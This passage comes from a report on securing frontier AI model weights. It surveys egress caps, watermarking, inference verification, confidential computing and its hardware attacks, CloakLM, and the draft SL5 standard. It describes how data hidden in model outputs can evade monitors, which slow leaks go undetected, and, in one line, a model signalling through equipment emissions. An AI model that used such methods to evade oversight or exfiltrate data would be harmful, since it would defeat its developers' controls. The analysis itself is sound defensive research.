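Caps are much less effective for services that send more than text. Brown and colleagues modelled a thief who controls an inference server and hides the weights in answers to fake accounts. They assumed that the thief could use up to 200,000 accounts and that a tenth of what each account receives could be hidden data. The next table applies their estimates to a model of 1.8 trillion parameters, or 3.6 TB, and assumes no other cap on traffic.

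| What each account receives per day | Data | Time for 3.6 TB | Time if compressed 32-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 pages of text | 30 KB | 16 years | 6 months |
| the same plus one image | 1.5 MB | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| the same plus 30 minutes of voice | 30 MB | 5.9 days | 4.5 hours |
| the same plus 30 minutes of video | 1.2 GB | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

The last column is pessimistic because neither small model could be compressed 32-fold without a clear loss of quality. Even without compression, though, adding one picture a day cuts the time from years to months.

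Brown and colleagues suggest keeping the language model on separate servers from the programs that produce images and sound. The language model could then send a short text description through a tight cap on outgoing data, and a less valuable model outside the cap could produce the image. This wouldn't work for a single model that produces both text and images, because it would have to sit outside the cap to send images, and the cap would then not protect its weights.

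### Changing or marking the weights

Besides slowing theft, a developer can try to make stolen weights less useful or easier to trace. Brown and colleagues tested three ways to do this.

They first trained a model so that its weights would be harder to compress. This made compression only 3–10% harder. If the thief's file grew by the same amount, an 11.6-day theft would take at most 12.8 days.

Another possible defence is to change the weights at regular intervals without changing the model's answers, so that pieces a thief collects in different weeks don't fit together. But a thief who knows about the defence can convert the pieces back to a common form. Brown and colleagues got one layer working again with little retraining, though rebuilding a whole model this way seemed much harder. *CloakLM* (2026) applies a similar idea to GPU memory by repeatedly changing where the weights are stored.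 It is meant for attackers who read the memory or the connections between chips, and it makes the model harder to piece together without slowing the service.

The most promising of the three was a forensic watermark, a faint pattern in the weights that identifies the copy. Their watermark held 128 bits, enough to record when and where the copy was in use, and took a tenth of a second to compute. It was still fully readable after further training on 1.2 million tokens. That is a mild test, because the thief in their compression experiment retrained on about 800 times as many. They didn't test deliberate attempts to remove the mark.

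Other researchers have tried harder to destroy their own watermarks. *Invariant-based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models* (2025) describes tests in which attackers deleted parts of the network, rounded the weights to 4 bits, retrained the model, or averaged several users' copies. In *Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, Liu, Shin and Wang (2026) give each licensee a differently marked copy of the model. They traced leaked copies to the right licensee with up to 100% accuracy when they had the weights, and at least 98.8% when they could see only the model's outputs. The marks also withstood several attempts to remove them, but the researchers assume that the thief lacks the resources for large-scale retraining from the model's answers.

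Liu and colleagues designed their method for customers who hold weights legally, as in the Mistral leak. A developer could presumably mark each data centre's copy in the same way, although it would need a separate signature for every version. A watermark can help only after a stolen copy turns up, and the developer might never get to check a copy that an intelligence agency used in secret.

### Checking the answers

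An intruder who controls an inference server can hide data in its answers by influencing which words the model chooses. The text may still look normal to a person or a filter. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, propose checking the answers like this:

1. The developer records each request, the answer, and the random seed, a number that fixes the model's random choices.
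2. A separate, trusted server picks some of the records at random and works out what the model should have answered.
3. Software measures the differences, and security staff investigate the suspicious ones.

Checking an answer takes less computation than generating one because the trusted server can process a finished answer in one pass. The server also needs to check only a small sample. If a service sends 500 million answers a day and 1% of them contain hidden data, checking one answer in 5,000 would catch about 1,000 answers with hidden data each day.

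Even uncompromised servers don't always give identical answers, because chips round numbers slightly differently depending on what else they are processing, and occasionally this changes a word. A thief can hide data among these differences. In tests on a 30-billion-parameter model, Rinberg and colleagues calculated that the check would limit a thief to less than 0.5% of the traffic's capacity. A theft that would otherwise take one day would then take more than 200.

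The paper gives the false-alarm rate as below 1% in one place and as 0.01% in another. If the rate is per token, 500-token answers would average about five false alarms each at 1%, and about one in every 20 answers at 0.01%.

A later study suggests that false alarms are a serious problem. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) tested the earlier rule by raising an alarm at the first token the rule classed as dangerous. The alarm went off in at least 98% of the 250-answer series that involved no theft, and it missed one type of attack completely. Rinberg and colleagues had not specified how to combine evidence from many tokens, so this was only one way to use their rule. Warr, who works at Anthropic, co-wrote both studies.

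Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues instead add up weak evidence over many answers, in a way that should keep the chance of ever raising a false alarm below 1%, but only if the traffic stays similar to the honest traffic they used for calibration. In tests, their method raised no false alarms and, on all four models, caught attackers who couldn't see the random seed, typically within 6 to 14 answers. Attackers who knew the seed and leaked data very slowly could still go unnoticed for all 250 answers.

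These slow leaks carried up to about 0.03 bits per token. If a service sent out 1 TB of text a day and every server leaked at that rate, a thief would get roughly 1 GB a day. The example's 2 TB would take almost six years to steal, or about four months with 16-fold compression. It isn't clear that such a leak could stay hidden that long, since the evidence would keep growing after the first 250 answers. Small secrets are harder to protect, since a 256-bit encryption key could leak at the same rate in fewer than 10,000 tokens.

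### Ways around the cap

An egress limit applies only to data sent over the network. Someone who can copy the weights to a drive and carry it out of the building doesn't have to wait 185 days, and the studies by Brown and Rinberg explicitly exclude this kind of theft. The limit also doesn't prevent distillation, which needs only the model's answers.

The developer also needs exceptions for its own work. Staff may want to download large logs or test results, which Greenblatt suggests handling in a neighbouring data centre with similar limits. Copying weights between sites, for instance to launch a new model in several regions, is harder to fit under a cap, because at 10 Mbit/s each 2 TB copy would take the same 18.5 days as the theft. The developer could send the weights over a separate fast link that connects only its own sites, but an intruder could use that link to get around the cap if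 any site at the other end has weaker limits. Delivering the weights on encrypted drives would avoid this, but it brings back the risk that someone will steal a drive. Thiergart and colleagues, whose draft SL5 standard would enforce the cap in hardware, suggest keeping systems that exchange a lot of data inside the same protected zone, so that less has to cross the boundary.

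## Can weights stay encrypted while a model runs?

Weights can stay encrypted while a model runs, but the only technique for this is far too slow for large models. Practical systems decrypt the weights and rely on hardware to block unauthorized access to them. This approach, called confidential computing, can slow a server by as little as 1–3%. It makes the weights much harder for a cloud company's administrators to read remotely, but researchers with physical access to servers have broken it using cheap equipment.

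Ordinary encryption destroys the relationships between numbers, so a chip can't do useful calculations on weights encrypted this way. If it multiplied the encrypted forms of 3 and 4, decrypting the result would give nonsense instead of 12.

### Calculating with encrypted numbers

Homomorphic encryption preserves enough of the relationships between numbers to calculate with them while they are encrypted. Suppose a simple scheme encrypts each number by adding a secret key of 1,000, so that 3 and 4 become 1,003 and 1,004. A server that doesn't know the key can add them to get 2,007, and the key's owner can subtract 2,000 to get 7. This scheme is easy to crack and handles only addition. Fully homomorphic encryption is secure and handles addition and multiplication, so in principle it could run a whole neural network without decrypting the weights.

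This method is impractical because it can increase both computing time and data size up to 10,000-fold, as Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) report in *Confidential LLM Inference*. At that rate, an answer that now takes ten seconds would take more than a day, and the example's 2 TB of weights would grow to 20 PB. The method also can't detect tampering with the calculation. Chrapek and colleagues conclude that confidential computing is currently the only practical way to protect a language model while it runs.

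### Confidential computing, step by step

Confidential computing runs software in a protected area that the rest of the server can't read. Engineers call this area a trusted execution environment. For a closed model on a rented GPU server, the process would go like this:

1. The server's main processor sets aside a protected area, usually a whole virtual machine. It encrypts that machine's memory with a key that the cloud company's software never receives.
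2. As the developer's software loads, the processor takes a measurement, which is a hash of that software.
3. The processor and the GPU each produce an attestation report that describes what they are running. Each signs its report with a key that traces back to a secret in the chip.
4. The developer's key server checks the signatures and compares the measurements with those of the approved software. If they match, it sends the key to the weights file over an encrypted connection that ends inside the protected area.
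5. The software decrypts the file there, encrypts the weights again for the trip to the GPU, and the GPU decrypts them on arrival.
6. If the model needs several GPUs, recent chips also encrypt the data they exchange.

If an administrator adds a line of code to copy the weights, the software's measurement changes and the key server does not send the key. But attestation shows only which software is running, not whether it is safe. A hacker who exploits a bug in the approved inference program would be inside the protected area, where the weights are unencrypted.

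Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, examined how NVIDIA's H100 GPU does this. Much of the system is secret, so they had to work out parts of it from patents and from the GPU's behaviour. During manufacture, NVIDIA burns an identity key into each chip, and only one small security processor inside the GPU can read the key.

Gu and colleagues found that code and data have to be in plaintext in the GPU's memory while the GPU is computing. *CloakLM*, the memory-scrambling study, likewise describes that memory as access-controlled but not encrypted. By contrast, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes the weights as encrypted in GPU memory, but its detailed breakdown covers only the links into and between GPUs. The memory is still hard to tap because it sits in the same sealed package as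 the GPU. Gu and colleagues think opening the package would probably destroy the chip.

### Which chips support it?

NVIDIA's support for confidential computing is the best documented. Its GPUs need a host processor with Intel's or AMD's own version of the technology.

| Chip | Publicly documented protection |
|---|---|
| NVIDIA H100 and H200 | protected GPU memory and an encrypted link to the host processor |
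| NVIDIA B200 (Blackwell) | the same, plus encrypted links between the GPUs in a server |
| NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 | one protected group covering a whole rack |
| AMD MI300 | works with SEV-SNP, a feature of AMD's host processors |
| Amazon Trainium | works with Amazon's Nitro system |

The AMD and Amazon rows come from *AI Security Priorities*, which lists both chips as available hardware for confidential computing but doesn't explain how much the accelerators themselves protect. Its list doesn't include Google's TPUs, although Google rents out H100s with confidential computing. This matters for Claude because Anthropic's two largest computing contracts are for TPUs.

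According to *CloakLM*, the protection also doesn't extend beyond each group of GPUs to the ordinary networks between racks, so a developer whose model or training run spans several racks has to encrypt the traffic between them separately.

### How much does it slow a model down?

Published measurements of the output a server loses to confidential computing range from almost nothing to more than a third. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, tested a server that customers can rent from Google. Asad and Grunseid, who work at Confidential.ai, tested newer chips with settings they chose themselves.

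| Test | Hardware | Output lost |
|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and colleagues | H100 | 4–8% |
| Wang and colleagues | one H100 | 15–17.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid, tuned software | one to eight B200s | under 1% to about 3% |
| Asad and Grunseid, standard software | one B200 | 35–39% |
| Asad and Grunseid, training | eight B200s | 10–13% |

Wang and colleagues give 17.7% and 21.1% for their two models because they divide the difference in speed by the slower speed. The table divides it by the normal speed, which gives the share of output that an operator would lose. Users also waited 22–28% longer for the first word of an answer.

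The GPU's calculations run at nearly full speed, so almost all of the slowdown comes from communication. Asad and Grunseid found that the host processor took 3.5 microseconds to send the GPU one command without protection and 15.7 with it. Their test program sent about 181 commands for each step of an answer, and protection raised the time per step from 2.6 to 6.4 milliseconds. When they recorded all the commands in advance and sent them as one batch, protection added only about 4% to the time.

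Training is harder to speed up this way because the GPUs constantly exchange large amounts of data and have to encrypt all of it. Loading the weights isn't much of a problem. The protected link carries about 10 GB per second to each GPU, so eight GPUs could load the example's 0.5 TB version in about six seconds.

Losing a few percent of output matters for a popular product. A service with 80,000 GPUs would need about 2,500 more to make up for a 3% loss and about 17,000 more for a 17.5% loss.

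### From demonstrations to real services

*EnclaveX* (2026) describes a complete design for confidential inference that connects an Intel-protected virtual machine to an NVIDIA H200. The EnclaveX software handles attestation and then takes no part in running the model, so it adds no delay beyond that of the protected hardware. As in the other tests, the slowdown shrinks when the GPU handles longer inputs or more requests at once, because the GPU spends a larger share of its time calculating.

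The test model had 8 billion parameters, less than a hundredth of the number in this report's example. Google's rented version comes with only one H100, according to Wang and colleagues. The H100's 80 GB of memory couldn't hold even the example's 0.5 TB file, which would fit easily on eight B200s.

*AI Security Priorities* describes projects by Microsoft and OpenAI on Azure, and by Amazon and Anthropic on AWS, to bring confidential computing to their commercial services. But according to *CloakLM*, most inference still ran without confidential computing in June 2026.

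### Attacks on the host processor

Thiergart and colleagues point out in their draft SL5 standard that Blackwell depends on the host processor to isolate the GPU's memory and check its code. If someone breaks the processor's protection, the GPU's protection may fail too. They also note that manufacturers exclude physical attacks from their security guarantees.

In 2025, researchers showed that such attacks had become cheap. In September, KU Leuven announced Battering RAM, which used a device costing less than 50 euros to extract protected data from Intel and AMD servers. It worked only on DDR4, an older type of memory. TEE.fail, published in October, extended this kind of attack to DDR5, the type used in current servers. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, put the cost of their equipment at under $1,000, compared with about $170,000 in earlier research. According to Schneier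 (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, the attacker also has to take control of the server's operating system, which a dishonest cloud employee might be able to do.

Neither attack read weights out of a GPU, but TEE.fail may give a thief another way to get them. It extracted an attestation key from an Intel server that had the latest security updates. With that key, Chuang and colleagues could sign false reports, and they passed NVIDIA's attestation checks while running programs with no protection. A thief who sent such reports to a developer's key server could obtain the key to the weights and decrypt the whole file on an unprotected machine.

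AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it would not provide a fix for this because physical attacks are outside the scope of its product. Intel took the same position in *TEE.fail* (2025). Schneier objects that physical access is exactly what this technology is supposed to protect against.

AMD and Intel had already stated this exclusion, and they expect data centres to provide the physical security. That is reasonable for a company that owns its data centre, but a developer that rents would be relying on some of the people it wants to keep out, which leaves a large gap in its security.

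A software update can't close that gap, because the weakness is in how the processor's hardware encrypts memory. Intel's earlier chips for personal computers used a stronger method, but it covered only 512 MB. Servers needed up to 1 TB, and Intel gave up some of the protection to cover that much memory. *TEE Anchor* (2026) calls waiting for better hardware unrealistic.

Chuang and colleagues suggest accepting attestation reports only from specific chips known to be in secure buildings. This should suit a closed developer, because it can find out which servers it rents. The restriction would stop a thief from using a hacked server at home, but it would not stop a technician from attacking an approved server inside the building.

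Some attacks don't need physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracted the secret behind the attestation key of EPYC Milan, an older AMD server processor. A developer can refuse to send weights to servers that use Milan, but it has to know about such a flaw before an attacker uses it.

Thiergart and colleagues want future accelerators to protect their own memory without relying on the host, and to resist physical tampering. They also want protection against programs that combine several permitted operations to copy data out. Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design, removes the need to trust the host processor, but manufacturers would need years to put such features into commercial chips.

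### Scrambling the weights in memory

Inference software normally stores weights in large, continuous blocks of GPU memory, in layer order, so someone who copies the memory can easily tell which weights belong together. CloakLM loads the layers in random order, scatters the weights across 2 MB pages of memory, and can reshuffle the pages later. It also sends meaningless traffic over the link between the processor and the GPU, which slows down anyone copying data over that link.

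Its developers, at Georgia Tech, tested it on models with 8 to 30 billion parameters:

- They copied a GPU's memory and tried to rebuild the model by testing different orders of the pieces. Without CloakLM, they rebuilt up to 11 GB of weights in about eight hours. With it, they couldn't rebuild even 64 MB in the same time.
- They simulated an attacker listening to the link between processor and GPU. Without CloakLM, the attacker recovered a small image classifier perfectly. With it, the recovered classifier's accuracy fell from about 90% to 50%, no better than guessing between its two categories.
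- Copying 48 GB over the link took more than eight minutes, up from 45 seconds.

Reshuffling takes about 1.5 seconds per GPU. Done once every thousand or so steps, it had no noticeable effect on users.

The memory test is less impressive than it sounds. The 64 MB consists of 32 pages, which can go in about 2.6 × 10³⁵ different orders, too many to try one by one. But a thief might look for patterns in the numbers that reveal which pages fit together, and one who already has the pages could work on them for months rather than hours.

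CloakLM also assumes that the server's operating system and hypervisor are trustworthy. Anyone who controls them can find the map of where each page went, so CloakLM offers no protection against the cloud engineers whom confidential computing is mainly designed to keep out. Its developers describe their aim as "cost imposition, not secrecy", and suggest using it alongside confidential computing.

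### A sealed box for weights

*AI Security Priorities* proposes a more ambitious solution, a secure weight module, which would be a tamper-resistant device that stores the weights and does all the calculations itself. It would accept a request and return an answer, with no general-purpose software for an attacker to take over. Banks already use sealed devices to protect encryption keys, but those contain fairly simple chips. A secure weight module would need the power of a full GPU.

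Three problems stand in the way:

- The device's answers must not gradually reveal the weights. Cryptographers spent decades making the outputs of key-storage devices safe, and nobody has done the equivalent work for AI models.
- Existing standards for tamper resistance weren't written with the most capable states in mind. Leading firms estimate that suitable protection would take 18 months to four years to develop.
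- The module has to be fast enough for large models. The proposal aims for a slowdown of less than 10%.

The complete module is probably several years from production. Part of the proposed chip's memory would accept weights only once. This suits a finished model but not reinforcement learning, where inference servers may receive new weights hundreds of times a day, so developers would still need another way to protect weights during training.

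### The NSA's December 2026 warning

On 2 December 2026 the NSA warned that leading AI companies had privately disclosed weaknesses in some encryption systems now in use. It didn't name the systems, but it urged operators of military and intelligence networks to move to its recommended standards immediately. Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances* cites a US official who said the warning was about a different discovery from the theoretical one Anthropic had published that week.

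The NSA and two other US government bodies also said that recent AI advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to encryption, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. Experts quoted in WPXI's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems* agreed current encryption wasn't broken, though the head of Cloudflare, who had been briefed, called the matter "a big deal".

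No public evidence suggests that a thief could now decrypt well-encrypted **stored weights**. Storage systems typically use AES, and its strongest version, AES-256, was on the NSA's list of approved algorithms that Stern (2026) presented in March. The list predates the warning, so AES-256 could still be affected. But the NSA responded by telling people to adopt its recommended standards faster, which suggests it still has confidence in them.

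There is more reason to act on **transmitted weights**. Before two computers encrypt a transfer, they agree on a key, and many still do this with elliptic-curve methods that a future quantum computer could break. The NSA's list replaces these methods with ML-KEM. The agency says adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later, and a spy could do this with weights travelling between data centres. The weights would lose commercial value as newer models were released, but a model that its developer withheld as too dangerous might still be dangerous years later.

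A developer can encrypt the weights file with AES-256 before sending it, so that someone who breaks the connection's encryption gets only another encrypted file. This helps only if the file's key is also safe. In confidential computing, the key server sends that key over a network, so a spy who recorded both transfers might eventually be able to read the weights. The connection that carries the key should therefore be among the first to use the new method.

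Attestation relies on digital signatures, and a thief who learned to forge them could pass off an unprotected machine as a protected one. Attestation could also be slower to upgrade than the method two computers use to agree on a key. Developers can usually change that method with a software update, but replacing a signing system built into a chip may mean buying new chips. The warning does not directly apply to weights in GPU memory, which are already decrypted.

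## What would protection against a state require?

Protecting weights against a state's top-priority operation would probably take new buildings, a network with no outside connection, and much stricter vetting of staff. The most detailed public plan is the draft SL5 standard that Thiergart and colleagues published in March 2026. It is only version 0.1, and it concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as construction and chip design.

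The attacker considered in the draft belongs to RAND's top class, with about 1,000 experts and up to $1 billion. Its techniques are years ahead of anything public, and it can use infrastructure and access that its state has built up over decades.

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that started work in March 2025, produced the draft. The group includes about 100 technical specialists, among them security engineers from frontier developers, and a separate group of executives. It wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding they need it. The task force is planning mainly for a developer whose models do most of its research. It expects such models to be worth more for internal research than for serving customers, and its design gives the public no access to them.

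### An isolated network with enclaves inside it

The developer would put its most sensitive work on an air-gapped network, which has no connection to the internet or any other outside system. A hacker abroad could not connect to it, and malicious software that got in would have no easy way to send files out. A spy would have to recruit an insider, tamper with equipment before delivery, or get into a building.

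The weight enclaves are inside this network and hold the only systems that can read protected models' weights. Those systems train the models, run them, and let researchers study how they work. Each enclave is in one building and runs only software that the developer has tested and signed. Nobody can type in new code and run it there, so an intruder has few programs to exploit, and a disloyal researcher can't use a script to copy the weights.

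Most experiments would run on the rest of the isolated network. An AI agent there could send a question to the protected model in the enclave, get an answer back, and test the idea on a confined machine with few permissions.

Hardware would limit how much data could leave each enclave, to slow any theft over the network. The draft does not specify the limit, which would depend on the size of the model. The protected model could stay below the limit by sending out only the plan for an experiment, which a less capable model would carry out.

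The draft forbids direct network links between enclaves, so someone would carry encrypted drives by hand for larger transfers, such as copying a new model to another enclave. The rest of the isolated network can connect several sites, including city offices. Each link between sites passes through two encryption devices from different manufacturers, so a flaw or hidden backdoor in one doesn't expose the traffic.

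### Rooms, staff and suppliers

Every computer on the network, and every desk with access to it, would be in a room built to the standards for US intelligence facilities. These rooms have unbroken walls, floors and ceilings, soundproofing, motion sensors, and normally no windows. People enter through two interlocking doors that prevent anyone from following them in. Phones, other wireless devices and video-conferencing equipment are not allowed inside.

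The rooms also need shielding, because electronic equipment gives off faint radio signals that can reveal what it is processing. TEMPEST is the US government's name for this kind of spying and the defences against it. Racks in the enclaves would have a second layer of shielding that weakens signals by 100 decibels, a factor of 10 billion in power. This would also make it harder for an advanced model to send messages by varying the equipment's emissions, a possibility the draft mentions.

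For staff, the draft sets out five tiers of vetting. Everyone fills in a detailed disclosure form modelled on the one for US security clearances, and the obligations increase from there:

| Tier | What it adds |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | background checks, a confidentiality agreement, checks on account use |
| 3 | reporting foreign contacts, limits on second jobs |
| 4 | interviews with the employee and references, notice of travel |
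| 5 | intensive monitoring, special rules for handling weights, limits on later jobs |

The company would repeat the checks every 18 months at the lowest tier and every 13 months at the highest. At least one person from the top tier would have to take part whenever two people authorise an operation on the weights.

The rules for suppliers are meant to stop attackers from altering equipment before it arrives. A backdoor in a chip could bypass every other defence. Developers would keep a list of suppliers, pass their security requirements down to subcontractors, and inspect important components, for example with X-rays. They would also test a sample of AI chips to confirm the security features work. If no supplier of a critical part is trustworthy enough, the developer may have to design the part itself.

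### How this conflicts with current practice

**Training across several sites** becomes very difficult because the sites have to exchange updates constantly. In the reinforcement-learning example earlier in this report, the training GPUs would send out new weights about 330 times a day, while sites that exchanged drives by courier might manage one exchange a day. The problem is delay rather than volume, since a courier who delivered one 20 TB drive a day would move as much data as a 1.85 Gbit/s connection running non-stop. Thiergart and colleagues suggest daily exchanges as a speculative option but accept that training across sites may be infeasible under their rules.

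A network with no outside connection cannot serve millions of customers. In *Security*, a May 2025 talk, Thiergart listed as an open question whether inference could continue at all under SL5. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) concludes that it can, at least for some users. The design uses data diodes, which let data through in only one direction, and mathematical proofs that critical components follow their specifications.

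RAND says such a data centre could be built today with proven technologies. But it also recommends starting on detailed designs and prototypes, so its judgement is about the individual technologies, not a working data centre. The fixed software and limited connections might suit an intelligence agency or an emergency service, but a popular chatbot would still have to use a less protected model hosted elsewhere.

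The biggest change for the people involved would be to their open research culture. Researchers at AI companies are used to trying out code quickly, working from home and discussing ideas across teams. Under the draft, they would have to work in sealed rooms, but these could be in city offices because, as Thiergart said in the talk, few leading engineers want to move to a data centre in the desert.

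The vetting rules may be stricter than the task force intended. Only people in the top tier can enter the protected rooms without an escort, and every desk on the network is in one of those rooms. Read literally, the rules would require a company with 1,000 researchers on the network to put them all through its most demanding checks or escort them all day. Yet the draft describes the top tier as a role for the few people who look after the weights.

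Thiergart and colleagues list many questions of their own. Besides the unsolved problem of screening incoming data, they ask:

- whether a private company can vet people well enough without government help
- whether any long-distance link can be safe from a state, even with several encryption devices in a row
- how low the cap on outgoing data should be
- whether an enclave needs its own rack, room or building
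- whether suitable AI chips will be available in time
- whether a company can credibly certify its own rooms
- how to vet foreign citizens, and whether California and Illinois law allows enough monitoring of staff.

If encryption devices could make long-distance links safe, developers might not need to carry drives between enclaves, and training across sites would become much easier.

### What Gladstone AI found in data centres

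A state might prefer destroying a rival's data centre to stealing from it. Harris and Harris (2025) point out in *America's Superintelligence Project* that RAND's 2024 security levels measure only protection against theft. Their report for Gladstone AI draws on interviews with more than 100 specialists and a November 2024 visit to an AI data centre with former special forces and intelligence staff.

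One of the former soldiers estimated that an attack costing less than $20,000 could destroy a key component. The site's head of security thought repairs would take six months to a year. Harris and Harris value the facility at about $2 billion, about 100,000 times the cost of the attack.

Outsiders can't check this estimate, because the public version redacts the component, the method and many of the recommended fixes. The estimate also comes from one expert's judgement, and nobody carried out the attack. Harris and Harris say that simple, cheap additions would block the least expensive versions of the attack.

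They also worry about equipment from China. Most transformer substations, which supply data centres with power, contain Chinese-made components that could be used as backdoors for sabotage. China could also delay replacement parts after an attack. One former intelligence official told them that the only guaranteed defence was to control the whole supply chain, from mining the minerals to installing the finished parts. That would take years, if it is possible at all.

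Another weak point is the baseboard management controller, a small chip that monitors a server's temperature, power and memory. It works even when the server is off, and it can read the firmware that starts the machine. ASPEED, a Taiwanese company, makes about 70% of these chips. Harris and Harris argue that this makes ASPEED an obvious target for Chinese intelligence, but the public report gives no evidence that anyone has tampered with the company's products.

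Gladstone's most surprising claim about theft is that some states may be able to read weights directly from stray signals. The usual view is that such signals carry too little data for this and are more useful for stealing an encryption key. Gladstone's team saw hackers work out the architecture of a small AI model from its power use, but an architecture contains much less information than the weights, and the rest of the evidence is redacted.

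Data centres have since been physically attacked. In March 2026 Iran targeted two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and debris from a drone damaged a third in Bahrain, according to Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* (2026). Iran later threatened a $30 billion Stargate site in the Emirates but didn't attack it. WilmerHale's *Data Center Security* (2026) warns that attackers could also target the software that controls a building's cooling.

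Rooms built to stop signals from leaking out don't protect much against a drone. Storing copies of the weights in several places would keep one strike from destroying them all, but each copy gives a thief another target. Copies also wouldn't replace the computing power lost in a strike, and a developer in a close race might not be able to wait six months for repairs.

### Know-how is harder to guard than weights

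Even perfect protection for weights would leave a developer's methods exposed. In its 2026 report on securing them, RAND calls these methods "algorithmic insights" and includes model designs, training techniques and ways of running models more cheaply. They differ from weights in several ways that matter for security:

| | Weights | Know-how |
|---|---|---|
| Where it is | files on servers | code, documents, messages and people's memories |
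| Size | 0.5 to 2 TB in this report's example | sometimes a few sentences |
| What a thief gains | one working model | a method that may improve many models |
| What a thief still needs | hardware for inference | chips, data and engineers for training |
| Main defence | keep the files on a few isolated systems | limit how much each person knows |

A cap on outgoing data does almost nothing to protect training methods. At 1 Mbit/s, sending 2 TB takes 185 days, but sending a one-page description of a training method takes about a fortieth of a second. An employee could also memorize the method. Researchers told Harris and Harris that some single ideas could make training ten times more efficient, and that one expert could explain such an idea to another in ten minutes.

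RAND cites research that supports a more cautious estimate of these ideas' value. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. A rival that stole a year's worth of such advances could therefore save about two-thirds of the computing power, but only if its engineers could put them to use.

The 20 experts RAND consulted worried most about people. An employee may reveal too much at a conference or a party, and a former employee takes years of knowledge to the next job. RAND's main answer is to divide the work into compartments, so that one disloyal person can't give away everything.

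At the lower levels this mostly means sharing sensitive work only with the teams that need it. To resist ordinary state operations, a company would also restrict foreign travel, require staff to report certain relationships, and review what they publish. Against top-priority operations, RAND's list includes on-site living quarters and a ban on remote work, and nobody could belong to more than one of the most sensitive compartments. The limit on compartments would be especially hard on AI researchers, who often make progress by combining ideas from different areas.

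A company can protect its weights and its methods to different levels. RAND gives the example of a company that guards its weights against ordinary state operations but its methods only against opportunistic criminals. That could make sense if the methods will soon be public, or if the company's likely enemies have no chips to train with. But if a rival state has plenty of chips and engineers, guarding only the weights leaves much of what that state would want unprotected.

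### Is it feasible, and is it worth the cost?

The argument for starting years ahead is strong for buildings and chips. A security expert told Harris and Harris that even SL4 would take at least 18 months to two years, and that SL5 would almost certainly need new facilities. By contrast, RAND designed its SL3 controls to be introduced within a year. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* argues that security features are simpler and cheaper to include from the start, and that some are impossible to add later. Edouard Harris told TIME that dozens of data centres could become "stranded assets" because nobody can upgrade them.

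The task force's target of 2028 or 2029 may be too late, because the models that SL5 is meant to protect could arrive sooner. In January 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that AI might be only one or two years from building its own successors without human help.

But a company that started a large SL5 site now would be building to an unfinished specification, since the draft leaves open how much shielding and separation an enclave needs. Harris and Harris suggest testing the security of a single group of eight GPUs before building anything larger. This looks like a sensible first step because it costs little and would resolve some of the open questions.

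Sceptics argue that no measures could keep a file in daily use from a determined state for even two years, and that adequate isolation would force a developer to stop most of its work. They also expect companies to adopt weaker versions of the protections and call them equivalent, which is a good reason to be wary of self-certification. No public test could settle the matter, because states don't announce which thefts they attempted or which ones failed.

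The objection is more convincing against a promise of permanent secrecy than against an effort to delay theft. Even leading states can run only a handful of top-priority operations a year, so forcing a state to use one to steal weights has some value. A two-year delay could also protect most of the weights' commercial value, though it would help less if the model were still dangerous after that.

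It is harder to judge how much this protection would slow research. Thiergart thinks the strict information compartments common in government would hinder AI companies too much. A developer that slows down may also lose its lead to a less careful one.

The disagreement depends on how much security slows research and how likely theft is without it. Suppose a developer is 12 months ahead of its rivals, and security slows its research by 20% for two years. The developer loses nearly five months of progress and stays about seven months ahead. If a theft would wipe out the whole lead, even perfect security would leave the developer with a larger lead on average only if the chance of theft without it was above 40%.

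Harris and Harris think the chance is much higher than that. They say China has almost certainly penetrated every leading US developer, so slowing down wouldn't sacrifice a real lead. Their evidence is mainly interviews with unnamed officials and employees. Their report also repeats a former researcher's claims about OpenAI's security, which OpenAI told TIME appeared outdated. Even if one version of the weights were stolen, that wouldn't wipe out a whole lead.

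No public study has measured how much SL5 would slow research, so the 20% is only an illustration. Some experts in RAND's study of know-how stressed the burden of strong security and others the need for it, but they generally agreed that it was expensive and that protection against states required it. They disagreed about which secrets justified it. The draft standard reduces the burden somewhat by applying only to models that the developer decides need SL5.

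Governments could help most with vetting and intelligence, because a company can't search classified records or see which employees a foreign spy agency has approached. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied OpenAI's and Anthropic's practices, wants developers to have access to classified threat assessments, according to Free Press Journal. *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (Arnold, 2025) goes further and proposes federal clearances for staff who work on the riskiest models, government audits of their data centres, and public money to share the cost.

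Ordinary US clearances wouldn't work well, though. Thiergart and Gladstone both consider them too slow, and AI companies depend heavily on foreign staff. A senior researcher told Harris and Harris that well over half of the researchers at leading US developers were born abroad. Excluding foreign staff would damage the companies the policy is meant to protect, and it wouldn't stop a spy from bribing an American. The government would need a faster process that can also clear foreign citizens, perhaps based on the one that lets US national laboratories hire them.

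Governments can also threaten to retaliate. Harris and Harris accept that no building can be impenetrable, and suggest making one secure enough that an attacker can't disable it without leaving evidence of who was responsible. A state that expected to be identified might decide not to attack, but only if it believed another government would respond.

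## What do laws and company policies require, and how well protected are weights today?

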